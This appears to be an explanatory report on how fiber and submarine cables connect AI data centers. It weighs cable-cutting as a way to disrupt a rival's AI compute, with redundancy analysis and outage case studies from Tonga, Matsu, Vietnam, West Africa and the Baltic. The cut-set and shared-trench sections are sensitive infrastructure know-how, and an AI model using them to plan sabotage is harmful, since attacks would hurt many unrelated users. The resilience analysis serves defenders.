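# Cutting fiber and undersea cables as a way to disrupt AI compute

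## How fiber and submarine cables connect AI data centers

Data centers that train and run AI exchange data with the rest of the world through optical cables. Long-haul fiber links cities and sites across hundreds of kilometers of land, and submarine cables link coasts across the seabed. Both kinds break often, mostly by accident. Some governments suspect that part of the recent damage was deliberate, and security analysts have begun to ask whether a state could hold back a rival's AI by cutting its cables instead of attacking its data centers. *Toward Undersea Cable Resilience*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, says that the AI race depends on the resilience of undersea cables.

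If someone cut every data cable into an AI data center, the chips and cooling would still run, because electricity reaches the site on separate lines, and the machines inside could still exchange data with one another. But no data could enter or leave the site. Users would get no answers, engineers elsewhere could not monitor their machines, and a job shared with a second site would have to wait for that site or continue without it.

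The harm from losing a data center's outside connections depends on whether the site is training an AI model or running one. Training is the computation that produces a model. Over weeks or months, thousands of chips work through a large body of data and adjust the model's internal numbers a little at each step. A site that is cut off during a training run may still be able to do useful work. Inference is running a finished model to answer users or to drive agents, which are programs that carry out tasks over many steps. Inference requests usually come from outside the data center and the results have to travel back, so a site that is cut off can't serve the public.

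### From the laser to the landing station

An optical fiber is a strand of very pure glass about as thick as a human hair. Light travels along its core, and a surrounding layer of slightly different glass, the cladding, reflects the light back toward the middle, as EarthDate's *Light Speed, Under the Sea* explains. A laser at one end sends the data and a receiver at the other reads it. Early systems encoded data by switching the light on and off. Modern equipment packs more data into each signal by varying both the strength of the light wave and its phase (the point it has reached in its cycle). It also sends dozens of wavelengths, in effect different colors, down the same fiber at once, each carrying its own data.

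Fibers normally work in pairs, with one fiber carrying data in each direction. A cable with more pairs can carry more data in total.

Light fades as it travels through fiber, so long routes need amplifiers. On land, the amplifiers are in small buildings beside the route. At sea, they are in pressure-proof housings called repeaters. The anonymous design exercise *Walkthrough* describes a 10,000 km system with 130 to 170 repeaters, one every 60 to 80 km. Repeaters get their electricity from shore through a metal conductor inside the cable. A submarine cable can therefore fail even if its fibers are intact, because seawater that gets through the insulation to the conductor can cause a short circuit.

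A finished submarine cable is no wider than a garden hose for most of its length, according to *Submarine Cable Frequently Asked Questions* by TeleGeography, a research firm that tracks the cable industry. Closer to shore, where ships anchor and fish, builders wrap the cable in steel wire and often bury it.

Submarine cables connect to land networks at landing stations. According to *How Submarine Fiber-Optic Cables Work*, from the trade publication SubTel Forum, the cable comes ashore through a duct to an underground chamber called the beach manhole, then runs to a building near the coast. That building usually houses the lasers and receivers, as well as the equipment that powers the repeaters. Land fiber then carries the data to cities and data centers. A question from a user on one continent to a model on another typically crosses land, then sea, then land again. A break in any of the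 three stretches stops it unless the network has another path, so damage far from any sea can cut an inland data center off from its overseas users.

### Bandwidth and latency

Bandwidth is how much data a link can carry per second. A 1,000 km link between two data centers that carries 1 terabit (a trillion bits) per second can send a 10-terabyte file, which is 80 terabits, in 80 seconds. If damage cuts the bandwidth to a tenth, the same file takes more than 13 minutes, although its first bit arrives as quickly as before.

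Latency is the time a signal takes to travel. Light travels through glass at about 200,000 km a second, so each kilometer of fiber adds about 5 microseconds. A 6,000 km ocean crossing therefore takes 30 milliseconds each way, or 60 for the round trip, and faster lasers or better receivers cannot shorten it. If a fault forces traffic onto a path twice as long, the round trip takes 120 milliseconds, even if the longer path has bandwidth to spare. This is an example of degradation, in which the service continues but with less bandwidth or more delay.

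The transatlantic cable MAREA can carry 224 terabits per second, according to TeleGeography. Such figures usually refer to potential capacity, the most a cable could carry if its owners installed all the equipment it can take. Lit capacity, which counts only the equipment in place, is often much lower, and traffic on an ordinary day is lower still. After a fault, only this actual traffic has to be rerouted.

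### Four kinds of network

AI computing relies on several kinds of network, whose lengths differ by a factor of millions. The shortest connects the chips inside a server rack, a cabinet about as tall as a person. Another connects the racks and buildings of a campus, a group of data-center buildings on one site. Longer links run between campuses or out to users. The distances in the table are invented examples, and the times assume that a signal takes 5 microseconds to travel one kilometer through fiber. Signals travel at a similar speed in the copper wires common inside racks.

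| Network | Example distance | Travel time, one way | Main traffic | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside a rack | 2 m | 10 nanoseconds | Intermediate results between chips | Inside one cabinet |
| Across a campus | 2 km | 10 microseconds | Results between racks, training data, saved copies of the model | Inside the site's fence |
| Between campuses | 1,000 km | 5 milliseconds | Copies of models and data, results of work that sites share | Long-haul fiber, sometimes submarine cable |
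| Out to users | 6,000 km | 30 milliseconds | Requests and answers | Long-haul fiber and submarine cable |

An attacker who stays away from the data center can cut only the last two networks. Breaking a rack or campus network would require entering or striking the site, which is an attack on the data center itself and the alternative against which cable-cutting should be judged. The densest traffic in AI computing, between chips working on the same model, mostly stays on the rack and campus networks, which a distant attacker cannot reach.

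The links between campuses are becoming more important, however. Mauldin's *Connecting the AI Revolution* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are building private networks between their critical data centers, and that Google moves computing work among sites around the world to wherever it finds power and free machines. Microsoft has built a dedicated network between some of its AI sites. Pooling machines at distant sites gives a company flexibility, but it also makes the company depend on the fiber between them, which a self-contained campus does not need.

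### How many cables there are, and who owns them

Burdette (2026), in *How Many Submarine Cables Are There, Anyway?*, counted 607 submarine cable systems in service and 102 planned. The count omits research networks and cables for private government use, so a state may have links that are not included. More than half of the systems have several segments or branches, and the 14 systems that cross the Atlantic do so in 18 segments. Worldwide, more than 1.5 million kilometers of submarine cable are in service.

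Submarine cables carry more than 99 percent of the data that passes between continents, according to *International Advisory Body on Submarine Cable Resilience* (2026), from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies. Satellites account for 0.37 percent of US international capacity, according to a figure from the US communications regulator that TeleGeography quotes. ITU's background page *Submarine cable resilience* gives roughly the same 99 percent share for all the world's internet traffic, which overstates the cables' role because data that moves between two cities on one continent often stays on land. Losing an ocean cable may have little effect on a data center whose users and partner sites are all on its own continent, while a break in the fiber to the next city could affect it a great deal.

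Consortia of telecom carriers traditionally owned submarine cables. In the late 1990s, private ventures also began building cables and selling the capacity. The heaviest users of cables then began investing in them. Google invested in the consortium behind Unity, a cable that entered service in 2010, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon later invested in cables too. *A (Refreshed) List of Content Providers' Submarine Cable Holdings* (Mauldin, 2026) includes more than 60 cables with investment from these companies, up from 20 in the first version in 2017.

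Technology companies can share ownership of the cables they invest in. Microsoft shares the 6,600 km MAREA cable with Meta and the Spanish telecom company Telxius, according to Sherwood News' *Big Tech's most important infrastructure is at the bottom of the sea*. In a common arrangement, which TeleGeography compared to a condominium in a report on how to protect submarine cables, one large company anchors the project, then sells spare fiber pairs to carriers and internet providers or swaps pairs with them. Damage to a cable that the public associates with one technology company can therefore also hurt its competitors and telecom customers who have nothing to do with AI. Some newer projects are both private and very large. Meta's planned Project Waterworth would run for 50,000 km and link five continents, according to CircleID's *AI Boom Spurs Record Investment in Undersea Cables*.

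Networks owned by cloud, content and AI companies accounted for 75 percent of the international bandwidth in use in 2025, according to Mauldin. That figure also includes video, social media and ordinary cloud storage, and Mauldin writes that he cannot separate out the part that AI generates from the data.

### How often cables break

The ITU estimates that submarine cables suffer 150 to 200 faults a year worldwide. The International Cable Protection Committee, the industry body that keeps the leading database of faults, recorded more than 170 repairs in 2025. TeleGeography reports that the yearly number of faults has fallen slightly over the past decade while the length of cable in service has grown by more than half. This implies that faults per kilometer have fallen by at least a third.

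Submarine cables have 150 to 200 faults a year over 1.5 million kilometers, an average of one every 15 to 20 months for a 6,000 km cable. But about 98 percent of faults happen within 200 nautical miles of a coast, and 43 percent within 12, so the waters a cable passes through matter more than its length. These counts exclude long-haul fiber on land, which has other hazards, such as construction crews digging through it.

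Fishing gear and ships' anchors cause most of the damage to undersea cables, though estimates of their share vary. ITU's report attributes 40 percent of faults to fishing and 25 percent to anchoring, which together come to about the two thirds that TeleGeography gives. *Risk Beneath the Waves*, a feature by Bandura, Murphy and Bryja for the think tank CSIS that Amazon Web Services helped to fund, puts the share at 70 percent. Two thirds is probably the best single figure. ITU's report is inconsistent about human activity as a whole, attributing more than 80 percent of faults to it in one passage and between 40 and 70 percent in another. The higher figure may include dredging and other work at sea.

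Vessel tracking has shown that anchors caused many of the faults that investigators once blamed on fishing. In 2008 a ship off Sicily dragged its anchor for 300 km and damaged six cables. Earthquakes are a less frequent cause but can do widespread damage, mainly through the underwater landslides they trigger. The 2006 Pingtung earthquake caused 13 cable faults within hours. Equipment failure causes some of the remaining faults.

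TeleGeography calls deliberate sabotage exceedingly rare. Bandura and colleagues agree that even suspected cases are few compared with accidents and natural disasters, but they point out that deniable acts are hard to document. An anchor dragged on purpose breaks a cable the same way as one that slips, so it may be impossible to tell from the physical damage alone which happened. Most faults never reach the news because companies commonly spread their traffic over several cables and keep running on the others until a ship repairs the broken one.

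## Redundancy: when a cut isolates a region, slows it or changes nothing

Cutting a cable can isolate a site or region by removing its last usable path to the outside. It can also degrade service, so that it continues but is slower or loses more data. Users won't notice a difference if the remaining links have room for all the traffic and are not much longer.

A cable provides redundancy only to operators that have a contract to use it and equipment connected to it. Whether a cut isolates a region also depends on how the region is defined. A country that loses all its foreign links may still have a working domestic network, so a data center there can keep serving local users. A campus whose only two fibers run along the same road can lose all outside connections while the nearest city stays online.

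Most cable damage has little effect. *Submarine Cables Face Increasing Threats Amid Geopolitical Tensions and Limited Repair Capacity* (2025), by the security company Recorded Future, lists 44 publicly reported cases of damage to submarine cables in 2024 and 2025, sorted into 32 groups. Only three of the groups involved substantial and prolonged disruption. In all three, several cables failed at once and the worst-hit countries had no reliable alternative. The true share of serious cases is probably below three in 32, because many faults go unreported and are missing from the count.

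A region's best protection is route diversity, meaning paths that do not share a trench, seabed corridor, landing station or other single point of failure. Buying capacity from two companies does not guarantee this diversity, since both may rent fibers in the same cable or have cables that lie side by side.

### How traffic finds another path

When a fiber breaks, the receiver at the far end stops detecting light and raises an alarm within milliseconds. Some operators keep a second fiber ready on another route, and equipment at the two ends can switch to it in about 50 milliseconds, which few users would notice.

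Without a standby fiber, routers have to reroute the traffic. These are the machines that read the destination of each packet of data and choose its next link. Inside one operator's network, every router holds a map of that operator's links. When a link breaks, the routers beside it notify the others, and every router updates its map and recalculates its best paths. Traffic usually moves to the new paths within a fraction of a second to a few seconds.

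Finding a path through other operators' networks takes longer, because no operator has a full map of anyone else's. Each network's routers use the Border Gateway Protocol to announce to neighboring networks which blocks of internet addresses they can reach. After a break, the routers withdraw the announcements that are no longer true. Neighboring networks switch to the next best route they have received and pass the change on to their own neighbors, and a network may try several dead paths before it settles on one that works. If an operator's existing contracts don't cover a working path, its staff have to buy capacity elsewhere and connect it, which can take days.

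Public routing records show that the disruption can be uneven. Sahoo and Acharya (2026), in *Disjoint in Name Only*, replayed the hour around each of several physical incidents from 2024 and looked for pairs of networks that withdrew routes in the same minute, as might happen if both had lost the same cable. None of the 12 monitored pairs did. The withdrawals came in staggered bursts, and one large network that depended on a damaged cable kept withdrawing routes for the whole hour.

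A new path may not have room for the traffic. The Border Gateway Protocol doesn't account for how full a link is. Routers choose paths mainly by commercial preference and the number of networks crossed, so they may send everything to a link that is already busy. Packets then wait in a queue, which raises latency, and once the queue is full the router drops any more that arrive. The computers at either end detect the losses and send more slowly. For users, the connection still works, but pages load slowly and calls break up. Operators can ease the problem by moving some traffic by hand or giving priority to hospitals and banks, but neither measure adds bandwidth. *Who Repairs the Internet in Wartime?* (Nikolich and Gallo, 2026) raises the same concern, that rerouting works well for single faults but several at once can use up the spare capacity.

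### Five links at 60 percent load

Suppose a region has five links to the rest of the world, with capacities of 35, 25, 20, 12 and 8 terabits per second, or 100 in all. The links carry 60 terabits per second of traffic, so they are 60 percent full on average. Suppose also, to keep the arithmetic simple, that operators can move traffic freely between links, though real contracts restrict this.

The region can lose any one link and still carry all its traffic. The worst single failure removes 35 terabits of capacity and leaves 65, so the remaining links run 92 percent full. Users might notice some delay at busy times.

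When two links fail, the effect depends on which two. Losing the two smallest leaves 80 terabits, which is more than enough for the region's traffic. Losing the two largest leaves 40 terabits, enough for only two-thirds of it. Five of the ten possible pairs of failures leave too little capacity. After four failures, the region depends on a single link, which can carry 58 percent of the traffic if it is the largest and 13 percent if it is the smallest.

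The number of surviving links is therefore a poor guide to whether the region has enough capacity. The region needs 60 terabits, which the two largest links can carry exactly if the other three fail, but those three can carry only 40 if the two largest fail.

Now suppose that the two largest links run through the same trench. One careless digger can break both.

| Separate breaks | Worst case with five separate routes | Worst case if the two largest links share a trench |
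|---|---|---|
| One | 65 terabits left, all traffic carried | 40 terabits left, 67 percent carried |
| Two | 40 terabits left, 67 percent carried | 20 terabits left, 33 percent carried |
| Four | 8 terabits left, 13 percent carried | Nothing left, region isolated |

A cut set is a group of links that isolates a region if all of them are lost. Here the cut set contains all five links, but because of the shared trench, four separate breaks would remove them all instead of five. A smaller area inside the region can have a much smaller cut set. If a campus has only two fibers to the nearest city, those two are its cut set, however many submarine cables land on the coast.

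Sharing a trench also makes links fail together more often. Suppose each link is out of service 5 percent of the time. If faults are independent, the two largest links are out together for about 22 hours a year. If a fifth of each link's downtime comes from damage to the shared trench, they are out together for more than four days a year, even though each link's total downtime is unchanged. If faults were independent, all five links would be out at once for about ten seconds a year, so coincidence alone will almost never isolate a region like this one. That would take an event that damages many links together, such as an earthquake, or a person who chooses which ones to cut, and accident rates are of little use in estimating the odds of a deliberate attack.

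### Tonga and Matsu: one or two cables

The Pacific island nation of Tonga had a single international cable, so breaking that one link could isolate the country. A volcanic eruption broke it in several places on 15 January 2022. *Internet is back in Tonga after 38 days of outage* (Tomé, 2022) tracks the outage using traffic measured by the internet company Cloudflare. Traffic almost stopped, some satellite use appeared after a few days, and traffic returned to normal only on 22 February, after a ship had replaced 92 km of the 827 km cable.

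Satellites ended Tonga's isolation but left its service severely degraded. Three weeks after the eruption, one of the country's two main telecom companies had a little over 250 megabits per second of satellite capacity, and its chief executive put the country's needs at more than 2,000. *Tonga starving for data as satellite capacity meets only 12.5% of demand* (Fonua, 2022) reports that the company reconnected fixed-line customers in batches and limited mobile data to the hours between 5 p.m. and 5 a.m. The headline's 12.5 percent compares one company's supply with the whole country's demand, so the national figure was probably somewhat higher. Tonga's outer islands depended on a separate domestic cable that also broke, and Nikolich and Gallo put full restoration at almost 18 months.

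Taiwan's Matsu islands, which lie close to the Chinese coast, had two cables to the main island. A Chinese fishing boat allegedly damaged one on 2 February 2023, and the operator, Chunghwa Telecom, quickly moved the traffic to the other, according to Total Telecom's *Damage to Taiwan's submarine cables highlights rising China tensions*. Little changed for the islanders until six days later, when a Chinese cargo ship allegedly damaged the second cable and they lost most of their bandwidth.

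Matsu had lost all its cables but was not isolated by the definition above, because a microwave radio link to the main island kept working. The link carried 2.2 gigabits per second, about a quarter of the 8 to 9 gigabits that the islands used at peak times. Recorded Future says that it restored only 5 percent of the cables' bandwidth. The two figures are compatible if the 5 percent is a share of the cables' capacity rather than of actual use, but Recorded Future does not explain the basis of its estimate. The comparison with peak use is a better measure of the effect on users.

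By early March, Chunghwa Telecom had raised the link to 3.8 gigabits per second (Taipei Times, 2023). That was still less than half of peak demand, but the company expected most people to have no trouble getting online at home or on their phones most of the time. Video on demand was the main exception. A region can lose half its bandwidth and keep more than half of its online activity, because a few uses take up most of the capacity and people can go without them for a while. Limited access lasted 50 days and ended when a ship repaired just one of the two cables, according to the Internet Society's *After Chinese Vessels Cut Matsu Internet Cables*.

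In early 2025 both of Matsu's cables failed again, and this time the ministry blamed natural deterioration. By then the microwave link could carry 12.6 gigabits per second against a peak of 9.5, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Taiwan-Matsu Subsea Cable No.2 Completely Broken*. Taipei Times (2025) reported that Chunghwa Telecom had the backup running within an hour of the ministry's request in January, and Taiwan News reported no effect on communications. The larger backup is the most likely reason the second loss did so little harm, although bad weather and high tides had interfered with the microwave signal in 2023.

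### Vietnam and West Africa: several cables at once

Separate faults can add up when repairs are slow, as they did in Vietnam. The country had five international submarine cables, and four developed faults one after another between late November 2022 and late January 2023. Some lost only part of their route, such as one cable's connection toward Hong Kong. In February, *Vietnam's internet infrastructure hangs by a thin thread* (2023), from the news site VnExpress, described the oldest cable, then close to retirement, as the only one still fully working, but that cable soon failed too.

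The faults cut Vietnam's international internet traffic by 75 percent, according to Tuoi Tre News. Vietnam stayed connected through fiber across its land borders. Operators opened more capacity on those land links from 10 February, and half of international capacity had been restored later that month, according to *Last undersea Internet cable connecting Vietnam with the world breaks down* (2023), a VietnamPlus report. In a VnExpress survey, 95 percent of more than 13,900 respondents had noticed slower connections. People with complaints were probably more likely to answer, so the survey is better evidence that the problem was widespread than of its exact extent.

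All five cables were back in service by late November 2023. VietNamNet's *Repairs completed on five broken undersea cables linked to Vietnam* shows that the repair completed then was to a cable that had broken again on 27 September. Nikolich and Gallo's count of nine months from the February failures to full restoration therefore overstates how long the original damage lasted.

In a later episode, four of Vietnam's six cables were out of service, almost as bad as 2023 by cable count. But W.Media's *Four out of six subsea cables in Vietnam out of service* describes service as generally stable, because operators had rerouted traffic and added capacity on other connections.

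On 14 March 2024, a suspected underwater rock slide off Côte d'Ivoire disabled four cables at once where their routes converged. Thirteen countries had degraded service or a near-total outage, according to the Internet Society's *2024 West Africa Submarine Cable Outage Report* (2024). Côte d'Ivoire had a near-total outage even though a fifth cable on a different route survived. That cable kept some service going but evidently could not replace the other four.

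The countries that did better could reach Equiano, a Google cable that does not land in Côte d'Ivoire. Operators reached it over fiber that crosses land borders, and its traffic rose fourfold, so most of its lit capacity must have been idle before. Landlocked Niger stayed online through satellites and its neighbors' fiber. Local internet exchanges, the sites where networks swap traffic directly, also kept running, so people could still reach content stored in their own countries.

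The damage also stopped some Microsoft services in African countries that had not lost a cable, until the company rerouted its traffic later the same day. Mobile payments and cloud applications had problems for several days, according to Recorded Future. The repairs took much longer. One cable was back by 6 April, and the operator of the last expected to finish by mid-May. Users can thus have most of their service back while the cables are still broken, but there is less spare capacity to absorb another fault in that period. East Africa had this problem in May 2024, when two cables broke off South Africa. Damage in the Red Sea that February had already reduced the alternatives. Kenya moved its traffic to another cable, but Tanzania had fewer options and its service was disrupted more.

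Routes come together in many places besides West Africa. After the 2006 earthquake off Taiwan, engineers found that supposedly independent cables had all run through the same strip of suitable seabed, according to APNIC's *Tonga and fragility of long-haul networks* (2022). Sahoo and Acharya looked for similar clustering where cables come ashore, using 68 cable systems on 12 intercontinental routes. Depending on the route, between 31 and 100 percent of cable pairs on the same route landed within 25 km of each other, with the lowest share across the Atlantic.

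In a test on 11 pairs of cables where both cables were damaged in the same event in 2024, the measure flagged ten. That is a good result, but it came from a small number of events. Cables that share a landing area may also be far apart in the open sea. The measure is better suited to showing where operators should ask for detailed route maps than to predicting which cables will fail together.

### Shared trenches on land

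Long-haul fiber on land has the same problem. Digging a new route across a country is expensive, so operators often place their fiber in existing trenches and ducts.

*InterTubes* (Durairajan, Barford and colleagues, 2015), the first detailed study of how US internet providers share fiber routes, combined the maps of 20 providers with public records such as construction permits and lease agreements. The resulting map had 273 cities and 542 conduits, the tubes or trenches that hold the fiber. Of these conduits, 90 percent held fiber from at least two of the 20 providers, 63 percent from at least three, and 54 percent from at least four. The 12 most crowded conduits each held fiber from more than 17 providers.

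The 90 percent figure is probably a little high because of the selection criteria. The researchers counted a conduit as long-haul if it was at least 30 miles long, if it connected large population centers or if at least two providers shared it, so a short conduit between small towns could enter the map only if providers shared it. This bias affects the figures for three or more providers less, and they still show a great deal of sharing. The researchers also compared the map with 4.9 million internet paths recorded in early 2014 and found signs of additional providers in the same conduits.

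Durairajan and colleagues considered a network partition, a break that leaves two working parts unable to communicate, very unlikely in the United States once alternative routes through undersea cables are counted. They chose not to work out how many cuts it would take because of the security implications. For the 12 most crowded conduits, they proposed that a provider add one or two existing conduits to its network, which would give it nearly all the available benefit.

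The study is now a historical baseline because it describes the network before companies built today's large AI campuses and the private fiber between them. Later projects have linked physical maps to internet traffic, including iGDB (2022) and, for submarine cables, Nautilus (2023) and Calypso (2025). There is still no complete public map because operators keep the exact routes of their fiber private. Ponraj's *Anchors Aweigh, Networks Down* points out that standard measurement tools can show how long data took to arrive but often not which cable carried it. A customer who buys a backup link may therefore be unable to check whether it takes a different route.

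*Robustness Analysis of Australia's Internet Using a Multilayer Network Model* (Lang, Roughan and Ye, 2026) models six providers' networks across 13 cities and towns and groups links that appear to follow the same road, railway or submarine cable. It finds 51 such groups. All six providers depend on nine of them, so damage to any one of the nine would affect all six networks at once.

They then removed each group in turn, then every possible pair. No single failure cut any city or town off from the combined network, but 15 of the 1,275 pairs did. Another 96 pairs split at least one provider's own network, but traffic could still get through by crossing to a competitor at an exchange. Having competing providers therefore added protection even though they shared many routes. But the model tests only whether a path exists, not how much bandwidth it has or whether contracts might prevent its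 use, so some of the 1,164 pairs that disconnected nobody could still severely degrade service.

In April 2022, attackers cut long-haul fiber at several places around Paris within a few hours, and customers in a number of other cities lost service or had slow connections. Operators rerouted some of the traffic and restored most service the same day. In July 2024, during the Paris Olympics, another series of overnight cuts disrupted internet and phone service for some customers in several parts of France but did not stop the Games. Both times, the attackers hit several places in one night, and the disruption was mostly regional and short. Repair crews can drive to a broken land cable, but they need to wait for a ship to reach a submarine one.

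Damage on land can also disrupt connections that rely on intact undersea cables. According to Recorded Future, the security company Zscaler warned in October 2022 that cuts to several cables linking Marseille with other European cities had affected connections to Asia and the United States.

Redundancy can also be lost when separate network operators keep equipment in the same buildings. Sahoo and Acharya examined 47 operators and found that 153 of the 1,081 possible pairs had equipment on the same campus. A fire or power failure there could affect both operators, even if a customer had chosen them because they were separate.

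### Satellites as a fallback

Satellites provide excellent route diversity because they do not share trenches or seabeds with cables, but they have much less capacity. Three weeks after the eruption, the Tongan company had 250 megabits per second of satellite capacity, about one nine-hundred-thousandth of what the transatlantic cable MAREA can carry. Viettel, a single Vietnamese operator, had 8.9 terabits per second of international capacity in early 2023, more than 35,000 times as much as the Tongan company. The 10-terabyte file that takes 80 seconds over a 1-terabit link would take 3.7 days using all 250 megabits per second.

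Today's large low-orbit satellite constellations offer much more capacity than Tonga could rent in 2022, but a single region can use only a fraction of the total. The satellites are spread over most of the planet, so only a few are within reach of any one place at a time, and radio spectrum limits how much those few can send.

The delay on a satellite link depends on the satellite's orbit. A geostationary satellite stays above one point on the equator at a height of about 35,800 km. A signal takes roughly 240 milliseconds to go up and come down, eight times as long as it takes to cross 6,000 km of fiber. Satellites in low orbit are far closer and avoid most of that delay.

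Satellite capacity is also hard to buy quickly. The Tongan company's chief executive said that a large increase normally required more than three months' notice, and that an operator could not afford to keep much capacity idle in case of a disaster. Satellites are therefore most useful for low-volume, important traffic, such as emergency calls, payments and messages to the staff who run a network. They could keep some of a large data center's monitoring and control going after a cut, but could not carry its ordinary traffic.

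### Whether new cables add new routes

Burdette's count of 102 planned submarine cable systems does not show how many will take a new route, and some of the new capacity will only keep pace with demand. Telecom companies have forecast that Vietnam's need for international bandwidth will grow by 30 to 50 percent a year. The invented region can lose any one link without a shortage when its traffic is 60 terabits per second, but if traffic grew by 30 percent in a year, to 78 terabits per second, losing the largest link would cause one.

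Suppose the region builds a sixth link of 40 terabits while its traffic is still at 60. If the new fiber shares a trench with the two largest links, a break there still leaves only 40 terabits, whereas a separate route would leave 80, enough for all the traffic. The new link is equally useful in either place if some other link fails, which is one reason a company may reasonably choose the cheaper trench. The company pays the whole cost of a separate route, while much of the benefit goes to other users in the region.

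*Toward Undersea Cable Resilience* recommends that governments help with this by speeding up permits and sharing the cost of cables on different routes and at new landing sites. Taiwan is adding a fourth cable to Matsu, which will provide more capacity but cross the same strait as the others. Vietnam's newer SJC2 cable developed a fault while three others were out of service. In Africa, planned land networks would give landlocked countries more routes to the sea, and the Internet Society expects them to help coastal countries reach undamaged cables too.

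A few projects would open a new corridor. Nordic research networks are planning Polar Connect, a 10,000 km cable from Sweden across the Arctic Ocean to Japan and North America, partly as an alternative to the Red Sea. A fault in the Red Sea would not affect it, but its planned route runs close to Svalbard, where, Nikolich and Gallo report, Russian submersibles practiced disabling cables in spring 2026.

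## Baltic Sea cable damage from 2022 and its measured effects

Svalbard lost one of its two data cables to mainland Norway in January 2022, but the other kept the islands online. In the Baltic Sea, a well-connected region, five incidents between October 2023 and December 2025 caused twelve cases of damage to data cables. Researchers measured how some of these incidents affected internet traffic.

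News reports often count Baltic data cables together with power cables and gas pipelines. The damage in 2022 was to energy links. In February a tanker's anchor snagged the power cable to the Danish island of Bornholm, and in September explosions ruptured the Nord Stream gas pipelines. Losing a power cable can make electricity scarcer for data centers and other users, but it doesn't reduce the region's bandwidth.

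### The incidents in order

On 7 and 8 October 2023, something damaged the Balticconnector gas pipeline between Finland and Estonia, along with two data cables. Finnish and Estonian investigators focused on the Newnew Polar Bear, a Chinese-registered container ship, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Tensions Under the Baltic Sea*. In one of the cables, EE-S1 between Sweden and Estonia, four of the six fiber pairs broke and the other two kept working.

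The BCS East-West Interlink between Sweden and Lithuania stopped working on the morning of 17 November 2024. C-Lion1, a 1,173 km cable between Finland and Germany, failed about 18 hours later. The two cables cross on the seabed. Suspicion fell on the Yi Peng 3, a Chinese cargo ship that had been near both. Each cable was back in service ten days after it failed.

On 25 December 2024 the EstLink 2 power cable between Finland and Estonia failed shortly before 12:30, and by evening operators had also found damage to four data cables. Traficom (2024), the Finnish transport and communications agency, listed two Helsinki–Tallinn cables owned by the telecom company Elisa as disconnected. It listed two others as damaged, a Helsinki–Tallinn cable owned by CITIC and C-Lion1, which had been back in service for less than a month. Finland seized the Eagle S, a tanker carrying Russian oil, on suspicion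 of dragging its anchor across all five cables.

The data cables were repaired much sooner than the power cable. Cinia's *C-Lion1 Submarine Cable Fully Restored* dates the fault to 6:44 p.m. on 25 December and the completed repair to 1:37 p.m. on 6 January, a little under twelve days later. Elisa had also repaired both of its cables by 6 January, according to Reuters' *Finland's Elisa says its Baltic Sea telecoms cables have been repaired* (2025). Repair work on EstLink 2 did not begin until May, and crews had to replace about a kilometer of cable. Fingrid's *EstLink 2 electricity transmission link between Finland and Estonia* gave 25 June 2025 as the expected return to commercial use, six months after the failure.

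A cable between Latvia and Sweden failed on 26 January 2025. Its owner is LVRTC, Latvia's state radio and television transmission company. Investigators looked into the cargo ship Vezhen and later dropped their suspicion of sabotage. Cinia thought that C-Lion1 was damaged in the same area that morning, but the fault was minor and traffic flowed normally. Marine Link's *Baltic Subsea Cable Repaired* (2025) reported C-Lion1's repair on 14 March, so the fault lasted about 47 days without causing an outage.

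The table shows the outages that have a documented start and end.

| Failed | Data cable | Between | Suspected ship | Restored | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 Nov 2024 | BCS East-West | Sweden and Lithuania | Yi Peng 3 | 27 Nov 2024 | 10 |
| 18 Nov 2024 | C-Lion1 | Finland and Germany | Yi Peng 3 | 28 Nov 2024 | 10 |
| 25 Dec 2024 | C-Lion1 | Finland and Germany | Eagle S | 6 Jan 2025 | 12 |
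| 25 Dec 2024 | Two Elisa cables | Finland and Estonia | Eagle S | By 6 Jan 2025 | 12 |
| 26 Jan 2025 | LVRTC cable | Latvia and Sweden | Vezhen | 28 Feb 2025 | 33 |

C-Lion1 was out of service for 22 of the 49 days between 18 November and 6 January, which would have left any customer with no other route offline on those days.

Early on 31 December 2025, Elisa detected a fault on a cable between Helsinki and Tallinn. *Finland seizes vessel suspected of damaging undersea cable* (Oelofse, 2025) reports that the cargo ship Fitburg was near the site with its anchor lowered. *Russian-Linked Ship Seized After Subsea Cables Damaged in Gulf of Finland* (Converge Digest, 2026) reports that a second damaged cable belonged to the Swedish network operator Arelion, and dates the damage to late that day. The damage more likely happened in the morning, given when Elisa noticed the fault and what a Helsinki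 court later found.

That court convicted the captain and the boatswain in November 2026. According to Demokraatti's *Fitburg-laivan kapteenille ja pursimiehelle ehdotonta vankeutta* (2026), it found that the ship had dragged its anchor chain and part of the anchor for about 130 km, across nine data and power cables and a gas pipeline. This damaged two data cables but left the other seven cables and the pipeline intact.

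### How RIPE Atlas measures a broken cable

The most detailed evidence of how these breaks affected internet traffic comes from RIPE NCC, the organization that allocates internet addresses in Europe and some neighboring regions. It runs RIPE Atlas, a network of more than 13,000 small measuring devices, called probes, that volunteers connect to their own networks. RIPE Atlas also has more than 800 anchors, more powerful devices with steadier connections. Every four minutes, each anchor pings every other anchor by sending three small packets and timing the replies. This measures the round-trip latency between the two anchors and shows whether any packets were lost.

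In *Does the Internet Route Around Damage?*, Aben compared latency between anchors in the countries at either end of each cable that broke in November 2024. Sweden's 15 anchors and Lithuania's 5 made 75 possible pairs, and Germany's 100 and Finland's 12 made 1,200. For each pair, Aben compared the lowest latency in the hour before the break with the lowest in the hour after, leaving out the 15 minutes on either side of the break. Queues can only add to a packet's travel time, so the lowest latency is closest to the delay of the path itself.

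The text describes an hour-long window after the C-Lion1 break, but the stated times span only half an hour. If half an hour is right, there were fewer replies to choose from, so the comparison may slightly overstate the rise in latency.

Aben measured packet loss over a longer period, from 12 hours before each break to 12 hours after it. He counted a ping as lossy if any of its three packets went missing, which makes loss look higher than it is for single packets. If 1 percent of pings are lossy and losses are independent, about a third of 1 percent of packets are missing. He left out pairs that lost every packet throughout the period, which removes anchors that were switched off. A pair that the break disconnected would stay in the data because it would have replies from the 12 hours before.

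### Higher latency on some paths, no visible packet loss

After the BCS break, latency rose on 20 percent of the paths between Sweden and Lithuania. Round trips on the worst-affected tenth of paths took 10 to 20 milliseconds longer, equivalent to a detour of 1,000 to 2,000 km. Packet loss stayed close to zero, with occasional spikes that did not coincide with the break.

The C-Lion1 break raised latency on about 30 percent of the paths between Finland and Germany. On 20 percent of paths, the increase was 5 milliseconds or more, equivalent to a detour of at least 500 km. Between 0.5 and 1 percent of pings showed packet loss for most of the period, with no jump when the cable failed. *Analysis of Cable Cuts with RIPE Atlas* (de Kock, 2025) gives the same results. Aben presented the work in Riga in June 2026 with the same conclusion, according to *RIPE NCC Days Baltics* (Burdiek, 2026).

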